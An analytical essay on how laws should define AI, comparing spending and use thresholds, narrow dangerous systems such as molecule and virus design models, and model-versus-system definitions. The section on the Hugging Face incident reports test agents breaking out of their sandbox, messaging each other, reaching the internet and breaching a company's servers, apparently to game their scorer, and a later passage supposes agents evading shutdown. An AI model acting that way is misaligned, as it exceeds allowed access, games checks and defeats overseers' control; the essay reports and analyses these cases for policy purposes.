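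The proposal still uses a definition of AI. The $1 billion must go towards models meant to perform many intellectual tasks, with reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". This again compares AI to humans, but the comparison matters much less here, because a company that spends $1 billion a year trying to build such models can hardly claim not to know that it is doing so.

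### Revenue and spending

Existing laws mostly add a financial test to a technical one.

| Rule | Financial test | What it is added to |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | The model's training compute cost at least $100 million | A compute threshold |
| California's SB 53 | The company's annual revenue is above $500 million, for the heaviest duties | A compute threshold |
| California's automated decision rules | The business has revenue above about $28 million, or meets one of two tests based on personal data | A definition of a use |
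| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording | The developer spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development | A description of the research |

Revenue is easier to check than research spending, because companies already report it for tax and there is less room to argue about which project a cost belongs to. But a revenue test measures sales, so it would miss a start-up with $2 billion from investors and no customers, even if the start-up trained one of the world's most capable models. A spending test would cover that company.

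A high spending threshold could miss some developers of powerful models. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a company could train a 10^26 FLOP model for about $70 million and spend another five times that amount on staff and failed experiments, for a total of $420 million, less than half of Ball and Ramakrishnan's figure. Someone who removes the safeguards from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, would spend far less. A revenue test would normally miss government laboratories, because they sell nothing.

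Ball and Ramakrishnan have a convincing answer to the worry that a developer could evade regulation by dividing its spending among several companies. Courts and bank regulators already have ways of treating companies under common control as one, and so few firms work at the frontier that such a split would be obvious. They are less confident about small developers. If dangerous abilities spread widely, they say, rules for the largest companies would still be necessary but might not be enough. Strict limits on who may possess powerful models could threaten personal liberty, and might fail without international cooperation. They would spend heavily on protecting critical infrastructure, but admit they have no very good answer for the remaining risks.

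Their reply shows that the biggest developers need attention in any case, but not that a legislature should regulate only them. A legislature could, for example, add a lower threshold for specialised biological work alongside the billion-dollar one. Developer-based regulation may also come through a self-regulatory organisation. Lawfare reports that the US executive branch is considering one for AI, whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers, though someone would still have to decide which companies count as frontier developers.

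### The six test systems

The last column applies Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording.

| Test system | Canada's directive | Colorado's 2026 act | $1 billion spending test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. General model above 10^26 FLOP | Only when a department uses it in a decision | Only when it influences a listed decision | Yes, if its developer spends enough |
| 2. Tool-using agent | Same | Same | Depends on who built it |
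| 3. Biological design model | No | No | Only if a covered company owns it |
| 4. Search program | Yes, if it helps to decide about a client | Yes, if it influences a listed decision | Only if a covered company owns it |
| 5. Content-ranking system | No | No | Only if a covered company owns it |
| 6. Pocket calculator | No | No, by name | No |

For a general model, the spending test can apply before training starts, while the other two rules apply only when somebody uses the model to make a decision about a person. In Colorado, the same duties apply to an agent that screens job applicants as to a simple scoring formula, however little compute it took to train the agent's model. If a small company built the agent on a large developer's model, the spending test covers only the large developer.

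Use-based rules handle search programs unusually well. A chess program isn't used to make decisions about people, so it falls outside them, but a landlord in Colorado who ranked tenants with a handwritten formula and a search would owe them notice and an explanation. Neither case requires answering the Commission's question of whether such a program infers anything.

Colorado excludes product recommendations and content moderation, and ranking films isn't an administrative decision in Canada. The content-ranking system is therefore regulated only if its owner also spends a billion dollars on general models, and even then the duties might be unrelated to ranking.

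The biological design model processes no personal data and is not used to make decisions about clients. A large AI company that owned such a model would have to account for it along with everything else it was building. A university laboratory with the same model would fall outside all three rules, even though it could design equally dangerous proteins.

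## Can a system be dangerous without being general or humanlike?

The biological design model falls outside most of the rules examined so far. This is a serious fault only if such a system could do great harm. If only systems with broad or humanlike abilities can be dangerous, leaving narrow systems out of the rules matters little.

### Optimisation without a mind

Yudkowsky (2008), a writer on AI risk, argued in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* that people misjudge AI because they imagine a person inside it. People evolved to predict each other by putting themselves in the other person's place, which works because human brains are so alike. The method fails for anything built differently. His example is William Paley, an eighteenth-century theologian who inferred a designer from the complexity of living things. The actual cause was natural selection, which has no mind.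 Organisms vary, and the ones that leave more offspring become more common, a process that produced eyes and snake venom over many generations.

Yudkowsky calls both natural selection and human engineers "optimization processes" because they reliably find rare, successful designs among a huge number of useless ones. An AI that could do this well enough might transform or wreck the world without having emotions, consciousness or humanlike reasoning.

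*The Design Space of Minds-In-General* argues that humans form a natural class because they share the same brain architecture, but that two AI designs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia. It compares having a word for AI to having a word for "everything that isn't a duck". If this is right, legislators can't infer much about how machines will behave from any definition of AI that covers them.

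The argument is convincing about human-likeness but less informative about generality. Natural selection is not humanlike, but it is extremely broad, having shaped everything from bacteria to whales. Yudkowsky also worries mainly about machines that can optimise across many domains. A chess program is a powerful optimiser, but it optimises only chess moves. The danger of a narrow optimiser must therefore depend on what it searches for and how people use the results, and judging the size of that danger requires evidence about particular systems.

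### A measure with no human benchmark

It is possible to define machine intelligence without mentioning people. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, did so by turning an informal idea, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, meaning whatever is being measured. It could be a program, a person or a dog.
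- μ is an environment, which responds to the agent's actions and gives it rewards. A game of chess is one.
- E is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
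- Υ(π) is the agent's score, which Legg and Hutter call its universal intelligence.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about a millionth. An agent that earned half the available reward in the 10-bit environment would add 0.5/1,024, or about 0.0005, to its score.

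Legg and Hutter justify these weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. By this principle, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should guess 10 next, even though a complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects using Occam's razor as a basis for measuring intelligence.

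The formula needs no human benchmark, and Legg and Hutter admit they don't know how well a person would score. But no regulator could apply it, because K cannot be computed. Finding the shortest program would mean running all the shorter candidates to see what they produce. Some would run forever, and no general method can identify them in advance. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating the score from a sample of environments, but they did not build such a test. A developer could also dispute the choice of programming language used to measure K, since a different language can change which of two agents scores higher.

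The score doesn't compare systems with humans, but it still measures breadth, so even a regulator who could compute it would learn little about danger. The chess machine Deep Blue scores very low because it does well in only one environment, and a fairly complex one. Legg and Hutter rank it below a trivial program that records which actions have led to rewards. A biological design model would score low for the same reason, even if it could design lethal proteins.

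### Molecules and viruses

In 2021 a Swiss conference on arms control invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American drug-discovery company, to talk about how people could misuse its technology. The company's scientists had never considered the question, so they tested their own molecule-design software. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* reproduces the article that Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and Ekins published about the test in 2022. In under six hours on an in-house server, the model generated 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold, including the nerve agent VX and new molecules that it predicted to be more toxic than any publicly known chemical weapon.

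King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) points out that nobody made any of the molecules. The toxicity figures are therefore predictions, and some may be wrong. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concludes that the exercise showed how easily people could redirect a drug-design tool and how many molecules it would then produce, but not how toxic those molecules were.

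Arms-control specialists were also less alarmed than readers might expect from the headline number. In *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022) note that existing chemical weapons are easier to make than new ones, which limits what the model would add to an attacker's options. Invernizzi co-wrote both this paper and the original article, so the paper is probably best read alongside the article, as an attempt to put its warning in proportion.

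Biological designs produced by AI models have since been tested in the laboratory. *AI Is Learning to Write Genetic Code* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of a study in which two models proposed about 700,000 complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. The researchers tested 285 of them, and 16 (about 6%) produced working viruses. Some of these attacked *E. coli* more effectively than the natural virus used as the example.

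None of these viruses can harm people. Pappas reports in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* that they are more than 90% similar to known ones, and the training data left out viruses that infect plants or animals. But these precautions were largely voluntary, and the model is open-source. The study shows that a system with no humanlike abilities can design something that replicates, but not that it could design a virus dangerous to people, which may be much harder. Allison Berke, an engineer at the research organisation RAND, told Pappas that nobody knows how training data translate into such abilities, or how quickly those abilities will grow.

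Many such tools are already public. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Of 57 advanced tools studied more closely, 82.5% had at least one open-source component. Among the tools classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. This last figure seems to cover only some of the 57, so the sample is small, but it suggests that developers rarely treat danger as a reason to keep a tool private.

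Other safeguards come later, since a design harms nobody until someone makes it. Many DNA suppliers voluntarily screen their orders. In a computer-only study, however, the screening programs still missed about 3% of AI-altered versions of harmful proteins after software patches, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* reported in September 2026 that quite a few scientists think current measures are sufficient. They may be right about today's tools, but their view is harder to rely on for future ones because nobody knows much about how fast the tools will improve.

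### A crash and a cartel

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 involved a much simpler program. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, suddenly dropped nearly 1,000 points, then recovered to close 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). Staff of the SEC and the CFTC, the federal agencies that regulate American securities and futures markets, found that an investment firm had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, bets on the future level of a share index. The contracts were worth over $4 billion, according to *Crash Cart*, a statement by CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010).

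According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "regardless of price or time". If traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program would sell 900 in the next. If the buyers were fast-trading firms that immediately resold to each other, volume might rise to 30,000, and the program would then sell 2,700, although nobody new wanted to own the contracts. CNNMoney (2010) reports that roughly this happened. High-frequency traders and others absorbed the first sales, and the program sold faster as volume rose.

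Chilton said the crash had "no one culprit", since bad economic news from Europe had already made the market nervous and buyers scarce. The company that ran the exchange objected that the firm's contracts made up only 1.3% of that day's volume in the product. Still, according to the official account, a program that learned nothing and followed a short, simple rule played a large part in the crash.

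Programs that learn can cause a slower kind of harm in markets. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which competing sellers used a simple method called Q-learning to set prices. A Q-learning program estimates the long-run profit from each price it could charge, given recent prices. It usually chooses the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another at random, and updates its estimates based on the resulting profit.

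The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. If one program undercut the others, they punished it with a period of low prices before gradually raising them again, which made undercutting unprofitable. Human cartels enforce their agreements in much the same way. The result held when Calvano and colleagues varied the sellers' costs, the demand for their products and the number of competitors.

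How far this applies to real shops is less certain. *Artificial Collusion*, an article in Management Science, finds that Q-learning programs learn to collude only over periods too long to matter to a firm. It also criticises the assumption that all competitors commit to the same program and start it at the same moment. Real firms choose different software at different times. So the experiments are good evidence that high prices can arise without language or any intention to collude, but much weaker evidence that this is common.

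### What a feed can change

A large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election found no effect on people's politics when researchers switched off content ranking, although critics have long suspected such an effect. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested switching the ranking on as well as off. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned American users of X, formerly Twitter, to either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main sample was the 4,965 people who completed the final survey.

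About a quarter of the users had been on the chronological feed beforehand. Among them, switching to the algorithmic feed had these effects:

| Outcome | Difference from those who stayed on the chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Prioritising issues that Republicans consider important | 4.7 percentage points higher |
| Calling the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 5.5 points higher |
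| Holding a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 7.4 points lower |
| Identifying with a party | No significant effect |
| Disliking the other party more than one's own | No significant effect |

An index of all the questions on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. This is a small effect, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Small shifts can matter in a close election, although the experiment measured opinions rather than votes.

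Switching off the algorithmic feed changed none of these attitudes among users who had started on it, which agrees with the earlier Facebook and Instagram study. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the switch. The evidence for this explanation is weaker, because only 556 of the users who began on the chronological feed shared enough account data to be included in that comparison, and the increase in following political activists could be due to chance.

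A change of opinion towards either party isn't an injury the way poisoning is, and the study covered only one platform in one summer. The result is worrying mainly because a company could shift many people's views with a ranking formula that few of them understand. It also suggests that turning a system off may not undo its effects.

### Bounded, controlled and already regulated?

Someone could accept all this evidence and still want special AI rules only for general systems. They could argue that a narrow system's limited abilities limit the harm it can do, that a person decides to use it and can stop, and that laws on weapons, markets and media already cover the results. On this view, only a general system could deceive its operators, copy itself elsewhere or otherwise resist correction.

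The last point seems largely right. None of the systems in these cases resisted being changed or turned off. To resist, a system would need a way to detect that people meant to stop it and a way to prevent them. A drug-design model can only propose molecules. This supports treating broadly capable agents as a separate problem, because changing them or turning them off, the usual remedy for a faulty machine, might not work.

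But correction can come too late for a system that doesn't resist it. The 2010 sale disrupted several markets within minutes. Nobody can recall an open-source model once people have downloaded it, even though the model does nothing to escape.

A system with narrow abilities can also have wide effects. The flash crash fits the claim that these harms are bounded, since the market recovered most of its losses the same day. But a new human virus would spread without any further help from the model that designed it, even if that model could do nothing else.

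Human control is also less reassuring when the person in control is the source of the danger. In the drug-discovery case, the software did exactly what its operators asked. They were scientists preparing a conference talk, but other operators could have had worse motives. Keeping a system under human control is therefore a good answer to fears of a machine with its own goals, but it hardly addresses the risk of misuse.

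General systems could make that problem worse, as Pappas reports. Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University who works on biosecurity, thinks future AI agents might coach non-experts in biological design. Misuse of design models is now limited partly because few people have the expertise, and such agents would weaken that protection.

### Where another law already applies

Whether sector law is enough depends on the case. The table compares what it covers with what remains.

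| Case | Is it AI under the EU's definition? | Other law | What remains largely unregulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic molecules | Yes | The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the weapons, however people designed them | Developing and sharing the design model |
| AI-designed viruses | Yes | Rules on laboratory safety, genetic modification and dangerous pathogens | Training and releasing the design model |
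| The 2010 selling program | Probably not, since people wrote its rule | Securities and futures regulation | Little that an AI law would add |
| Pricing programs that learn | Yes | Competition law, if firms agreed to fix prices | High prices without any agreement |
| Content ranking | Yes | In the EU, risk assessments for the largest platforms | Most political effects in the United States |

The flash crash is the clearest case in which excluding a program from a definition of AI does the public little harm, because market regulators could act on the selling program without a definition of AI. Mary Schapiro, then SEC chair, said the investigation reaffirmed the importance of steps taken since the crash, according to ThinkAdvisor (2010). The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) also lists recommended regulatory responses. Widening an AI law to cover every fixed trading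 rule would mostly duplicate this work.

Learned pricing exposes a gap in competition law rather than in the definition of AI. Price-fixing cases usually depend on proving an agreement, and there may be none to prove if the pricing programs never communicate. The EU already counts a Q-learning program as AI, but ordinary retail pricing isn't on its list of high-risk uses. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) cites a definition of algorithmic collusion as high prices that learning algorithms produce "without human design to produce those outcomes". A rule based on that wording would address the harm directly, but a broader definition of AI would not. The same article mentions a lawsuit against RealPage, whose software recommends rents, and a Senate bill on the subject, so American authorities have not ignored the problem.

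Rules for content ranking differ by jurisdiction. The EU's platform law applies based on a service's size, whether or not the ranking software is intelligent. The United States has no equivalent federal law. Congress could pass one without defining AI, although free-speech law would probably limit what it could require.

The most serious gap in the law concerns biological design models. The weapons they could help design are illegal and laboratories have safety rules, but these restrictions mostly apply after someone has a design. Filippa Lentzos, who co-wrote the 2022 article on toxic molecules, told Pappas that the challenge is to connect existing rules to the new ability to design biology digitally. The EU's generality test excludes these models, and the one American compute threshold written for them is no longer in force. The EU's definition of AI already covers working design tools,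 so the missing part is a duty that applies to them.

That duty need not apply to every biological model. Bloomfield and his colleagues propose restricting access to the training data most likely to teach a model how to make pathogens more dangerous, much as only high-security laboratories may handle the Ebola virus. Governments could also require screening of DNA orders, whether a person or a machine designed the sequence. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* adds outbreak surveillance as another way governments could reduce the risk. Screening and surveillance don't require a definition of AI, though Bloomfield's proposal does require a definition of the dangerous data.

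### Evidence that would settle it

In biology, the argument depends on how much narrow tools add to what people can already do. Researchers could test this by giving teams of differing skill a harmless design problem, letting only some of them use a specialised model, and comparing the results in the laboratory. If the model helped only experts, access controls on a few tools might be enough. If it helped beginners without any general AI to guide them, the case for leaving narrow systems out of AI law would be very weak. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues test the risks of protein design with harmless stand-ins, so experiments of this kind don't have to produce anything dangerous.

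For pricing, the most useful evidence would come from real markets where competitors adopted learning software at different times. If prices rose only after the last major competitor adopted it, that would support the findings of Calvano and colleagues. For content ranking, researchers could repeat the X experiment on other platforms with people who had never used an algorithmic feed, and follow them for a year or more.

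Researchers could also test the claim that only general systems can resist correction. They could take an agent that sometimes evades shutdown in a sealed test environment and remove its abilities one at a time, such as writing code, persuading people or planning many steps ahead. If the agent stopped evading shutdown only after losing most of its abilities, generality would be a good basis for a legal definition. If removing two or three abilities were enough to stop it, the law should name those abilities.

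## Should the law define the model or the whole working system?

Some of an agent's abilities come from its scaffold, the software around the model, so a developer can remove them without retraining the model. Removing the ability to run code, for example, may only require changing a setting. Adding abilities is just as easy, which is a problem for laws that define AI by the model. California's SB 53 and the EU's rules for general-purpose models depend mostly on how a company trained a model, but much of what the finished product can do depends on what someone added to the model afterwards.

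### What a scaffold adds

Suppose a company's website stops working and an employee asks a model for help. In a chat window the model can only suggest likely causes, and the employee has to try each fix by hand.

With tools, that loop no longer needs the employee, because the scaffold can run each fix on the server. If one fix fails, the model can use the error message to choose the next. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) calls this use of outside software the "critical differentiator" between an agent and a language model on its own.

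Memory lets the system work for longer. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so without the notes the scaffold stores, it would eventually lose access to the early steps of a long job.

Repeated attempts turn an unreliable ability into a fairly reliable one. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

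1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 0.97.

The true figure would be lower against a real company, because attempts often fail for the same reason and a security team might notice the first attempt.

A scaffold can also run many copies of a model at once. Ten copies can make ten attempts in the time one copy takes to make one, or they can divide a large job and share what they find.

Access to accounts makes a model's mistakes more harmful, even though it doesn't improve the model's reasoning. A wrong bank account number in a chat window is bad advice, but an agent that can make payments would lose the money by sending it to that account.

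None of these additions changes the training compute, so a compute threshold treats a model in one chat window the same as ten thousand agents running on that model.

A scaffold can also make a model safer, for instance by requiring a person's approval before any payment. A definition limited to the model therefore leaves out the protections a scaffold adds as well as the dangers.

### The Hugging Face incident

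In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks, some of which may have no solution. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. Instead, they found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

METR and Redwood Research, two outside research organisations, counted 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). About 700 of those agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

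OpenAI took until 20 July to find that its own agents were responsible for the breach. Three days earlier, it had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

METR and Redwood concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's version of the scorer didn't make the check the agents were trying to defeat.

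A definition based on the working system would have been hard to apply here, because somebody would first have had to identify the system. OpenAI had set up many separate test runs, and nobody had designed or marketed the group of agents that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says that by pooling their work, the agents went "well beyond what any individual agent might achieve alone". A regulator who had approved each agent separately would have missed the danger they posed together.

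A definition based on the model has a different problem. Most of the activity came from one unreleased model that was "comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol", which OpenAI has since released, so a threshold based on scale would have treated the two models alike. The model was still a good place to intervene, because no agent can run on a model without its weights, the trained numbers inside it. OpenAI's response included quarantining the unreleased model's weights.

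### The network tests

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives stronger evidence that the model matters. The institute tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with better security than the one it used in April and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Since all three models faced the same network, most of the difference probably came from the models.

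Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. The conditions favoured the attacker, because no security team was watching and a setup error gave the model a head start. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still told organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

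The institute also switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so it tested a different system from the one OpenAI sells, though both contain the same model. A rule that defines the model treats the two systems alike. That makes sense for a duty to guard against theft, since a thief who copied the weights could run them without the safeguards. A rule about what companies may sell to the public should probably be based on the system with safeguards, so it needs a definition of the system.

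### Ten thousand agents and one proof

In September 2026 OpenAI used a group of about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The agents proved that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a group of agents that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message each other. They reached the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, having sent 2.7 million messages. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

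The system that found the proof is hard to identify. OpenAI replaced the underlying model with a further-trained version partway through. Its staff used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to put the proof into a form a computer could check. Under a definition based on the system, a lawyer could argue that this was one system, several systems in succession, or a group of systems under human direction.

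The number of agents may also matter less than it appears. The main model was already "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", and OpenAI did not publish a comparison with a single agent working for longer. On a related problem about fluids without viscosity, nearly 100 agents found a solution in about 50 hours. The Navier–Stokes result shows what a large group of agents running a very strong model can do, but not how much of the success was due to the group rather than the model.

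### What officials mean by an agent

The EU AI Act doesn't define an agent. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says there is broad agreement that an agent must be able to process input from its environment and take actions that may affect it. A thermostat does both, but the Commission offers these criteria only as a description, and says the Act's existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are enough to cover agents.

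The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, has a narrower description of agentic AI that excludes the thermostat. As Nannini and colleagues summarise it, agentic AI acts with limited human interaction, pursues goals rather than isolated tasks, and can plan and coordinate its actions as conditions change. In February 2026 the OECD instead proposed sorting agents by their autonomy, adaptiveness, field of use and scale of impact. That seems more useful for regulation than a single definition, because an agent that books meeting rooms and one that runs a power station could both fit the Supervisor's description.

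Nannini and colleagues think the EU was right to leave agents undefined, because a law that names a type of design needs amending whenever designs change. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that the Act's general definition of AI might not capture what agents do autonomously (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*). His doubt is hard to square with the text, which covers systems with "varying levels of autonomy" whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments. An agent that makes a payment or deletes a file does that more plainly than a system that recommends a film. The larger question is what duties follow once an agent counts as an AI system.

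### A small firm builds an agent

Suppose a firm with five employees rents access to another company's model, which took more than 10^26 operations to train. The firm trains nothing itself, but it writes a scaffold for the model and sells the result under its own name as an assistant for small businesses. The assistant can pay invoices from a customer's bank account and log in to the customer's servers to fix faults.

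| Question | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible for the agent? | The small firm, as provider of an AI system | Nobody, as a separate product |
| Does the firm have duties for the model? | No | No |
| What must the model's developer do? | Give the firm technical information, and manage systemic risks | Report safety incidents and, if its revenue is large enough, publish a safety framework |
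| Does access to payments and servers add duties? | Only if it changes the intended use | No, though the developer may have to consider the risk |

Under the EU Act, a provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service "under its own name or trademark". *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) reprints the definition. The firm is therefore the provider of the agent, and the other company is the provider of the model. The customer is a "deployer", the Act's word for someone who uses an AI system in their work.

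The firm's heaviest duties under the AI Act depend on whether the agent is high-risk, which depends on its intended use, not on the permissions that make it dangerous. Paying invoices and repairing ordinary servers are not high-risk uses in themselves, even though a mistake could empty a customer's account. If the firm sold the same agent for ranking job applicants, the agent would be high-risk even without access to money. Even if the agent isn't high-risk, the firm would have to follow the Act's transparency rules, and Nannini and colleagues list other EU laws that could apply to agents, on data protection, cybersecurity and product liability.

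A customer might also use the assistant for something the firm never advertised. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that draft Commission guidelines from May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses from its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer wouldn't be enough if the other documents suggested such uses were possible.

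If the firm excluded hiring and a customer repurposed the assistant to rank applicants anyway, the customer would become the provider of a high-risk system. The firm would normally have to help with documents and technical access. But it has no such duty if it "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt the assistant for high-risk use, so the customer could take on the heaviest duties without that help. The high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027.

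The firm takes on no duties for the model, because only someone who retrains a model on a very large scale becomes its provider. According to the European Commission, the developer must tell the firm what tasks the model is for and how to integrate it. The makers of the payment and server tools are usually neither model providers nor system providers, so the Act mostly leaves their responsibilities to contracts. Gardhouse and colleagues call this perhaps the "thorniest" case of responsibility divided among many parties.

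*Mind The Gap* (2026) argues that the distinction between provider and deployer breaks down when a deployer builds an agent around somebody else's open model and connects it to a live database. That goes too far, since a company that builds an agent for its own use can be both provider and deployer. The difficulty is that the firm knows which accounts its agent can use but little about how the model behaves. The developer, who knows the model, has never seen the software the firm built around it.

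The EU's rules for models partly account for this. The European Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive when it designates a model as a systemic risk. A voluntary EU code also calls for developers to test such models inside larger systems with tools and scaffolds. Developers can't test every scaffold their customers will write, but testing a model with a capable one should reveal more than asking it questions in a chat window.

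SB 53 is simpler. Its duties apply to a frontier developer, defined as someone who has "trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The small firm has done neither, so these duties don't apply to it.

The law's vocabulary could still mislead a reader. An earlier version of the bill defined an "artificial intelligence model" as an engineered or machine-based *system* that infers outputs from its inputs, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Under that wording, a lawyer could call the whole agent a model. That would not change the firm's duties, which depend on who did the training.

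California requires a model's developer to consider what agents could do. According to ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the state's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that commits theft or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, if the harm is large enough. The definition excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software only if the model didn't materially contribute to it. A developer would struggle to rely on that exclusion if its model had chosen each step of a theft.

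If the firm had used a model trained with less than 10^26 operations, nobody would have duties under SB 53. According to a later California State Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed the bill to exclude such models in response to opposition. Gardhouse and colleagues criticise California and New York for focusing on large developers, because smaller companies can also build highly capable agents.

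### General ability from many narrow agents

A more radical objection to both kinds of definition is that the most capable AI might not be a single model or product. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) argues that AGI could first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that pass work to one another, none of them generally intelligent on its own.

In one example, four agents produce a financial report. Agent A divides up the job. Agent B searches for company filings and market news, agent C extracts the figures, and agent D writes code to analyse the trends. Agent A then combines the results. Together, the agents can produce a financial analysis that none of them could produce alone.

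Companies can save money by building groups of specialist agents, because a cheap specialist is often good enough for a task that would be expensive to run on the best general model. Common standards for communication between agents make it easier to combine specialists from different companies. The group's general ability might then grow slowly as specialists join, or jump when somebody introduces better software for assigning the work.

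The financial report is not a very convincing example, because a single agent with a search tool, a document reader and permission to run code could now do all four jobs. Tomašev and colleagues also wrote in 2025 that most models could manage only software tasks that take people less than three hours, but the best agents of late 2026 can manage longer ones. A single general agent may therefore arrive before the patchwork does.

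The cases from 2026 support part of their argument. Groups of agents can do things that their members probably couldn't do alone, and the Hugging Face attackers divided up the work without anyone telling them to. But those agents mostly ran on one model, and so did the Navier–Stokes agents, apart from the upgrade. They were closer to copies of one worker than to a market of specialists with different owners.

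If a true patchwork did appear, current definitions would fit it badly. Draft EU guidance treats AI systems linked in one high-risk use as a single high-risk system, according to *Boiling the Frog* (2026). The guidance would cover agents A to D if one company used them together to screen job applicants. It is less clear how the guidance would apply to thousands of agents that buy services from each other under different owners, because nobody has placed the whole network on the market. Each model might also be below every compute threshold, and each agent might be harmless on its own.

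Tomašev and colleagues would therefore also regulate the places where agents interact. They propose markets separated from the open internet, with approved gateways for outside data and human checks before an agent's output affects real systems. They would identify a patchwork AGI by looking for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. They admit that there may be no clear moment when one arrives, in which case its arrival would be a poor trigger for a legal duty.

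### The fewest hands

The best argument for defining the model is that it gives regulators fewer things to oversee. A few companies train the most capable models, while anyone who can write software can build a scaffold. Kumar and Manning forecast 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, which is a manageable number for a regulator. People could build millions of agents on those models.

Some safeguards also work better when built into the model. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of preventing an agent from producing prohibited content, which a model developer can do once for everybody. If the law left this to agent makers, thousands of small firms would each have to add their own filter, and some would do it badly.

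This argument is weaker for open-weight models, since a developer can't repair the safeguards in copies that people have already downloaded. OpenAI expects that many models from other developers, including open-source ones, will soon be about as capable as those in the July incident. If that happens, models this capable will no longer be controlled by only a few developers.

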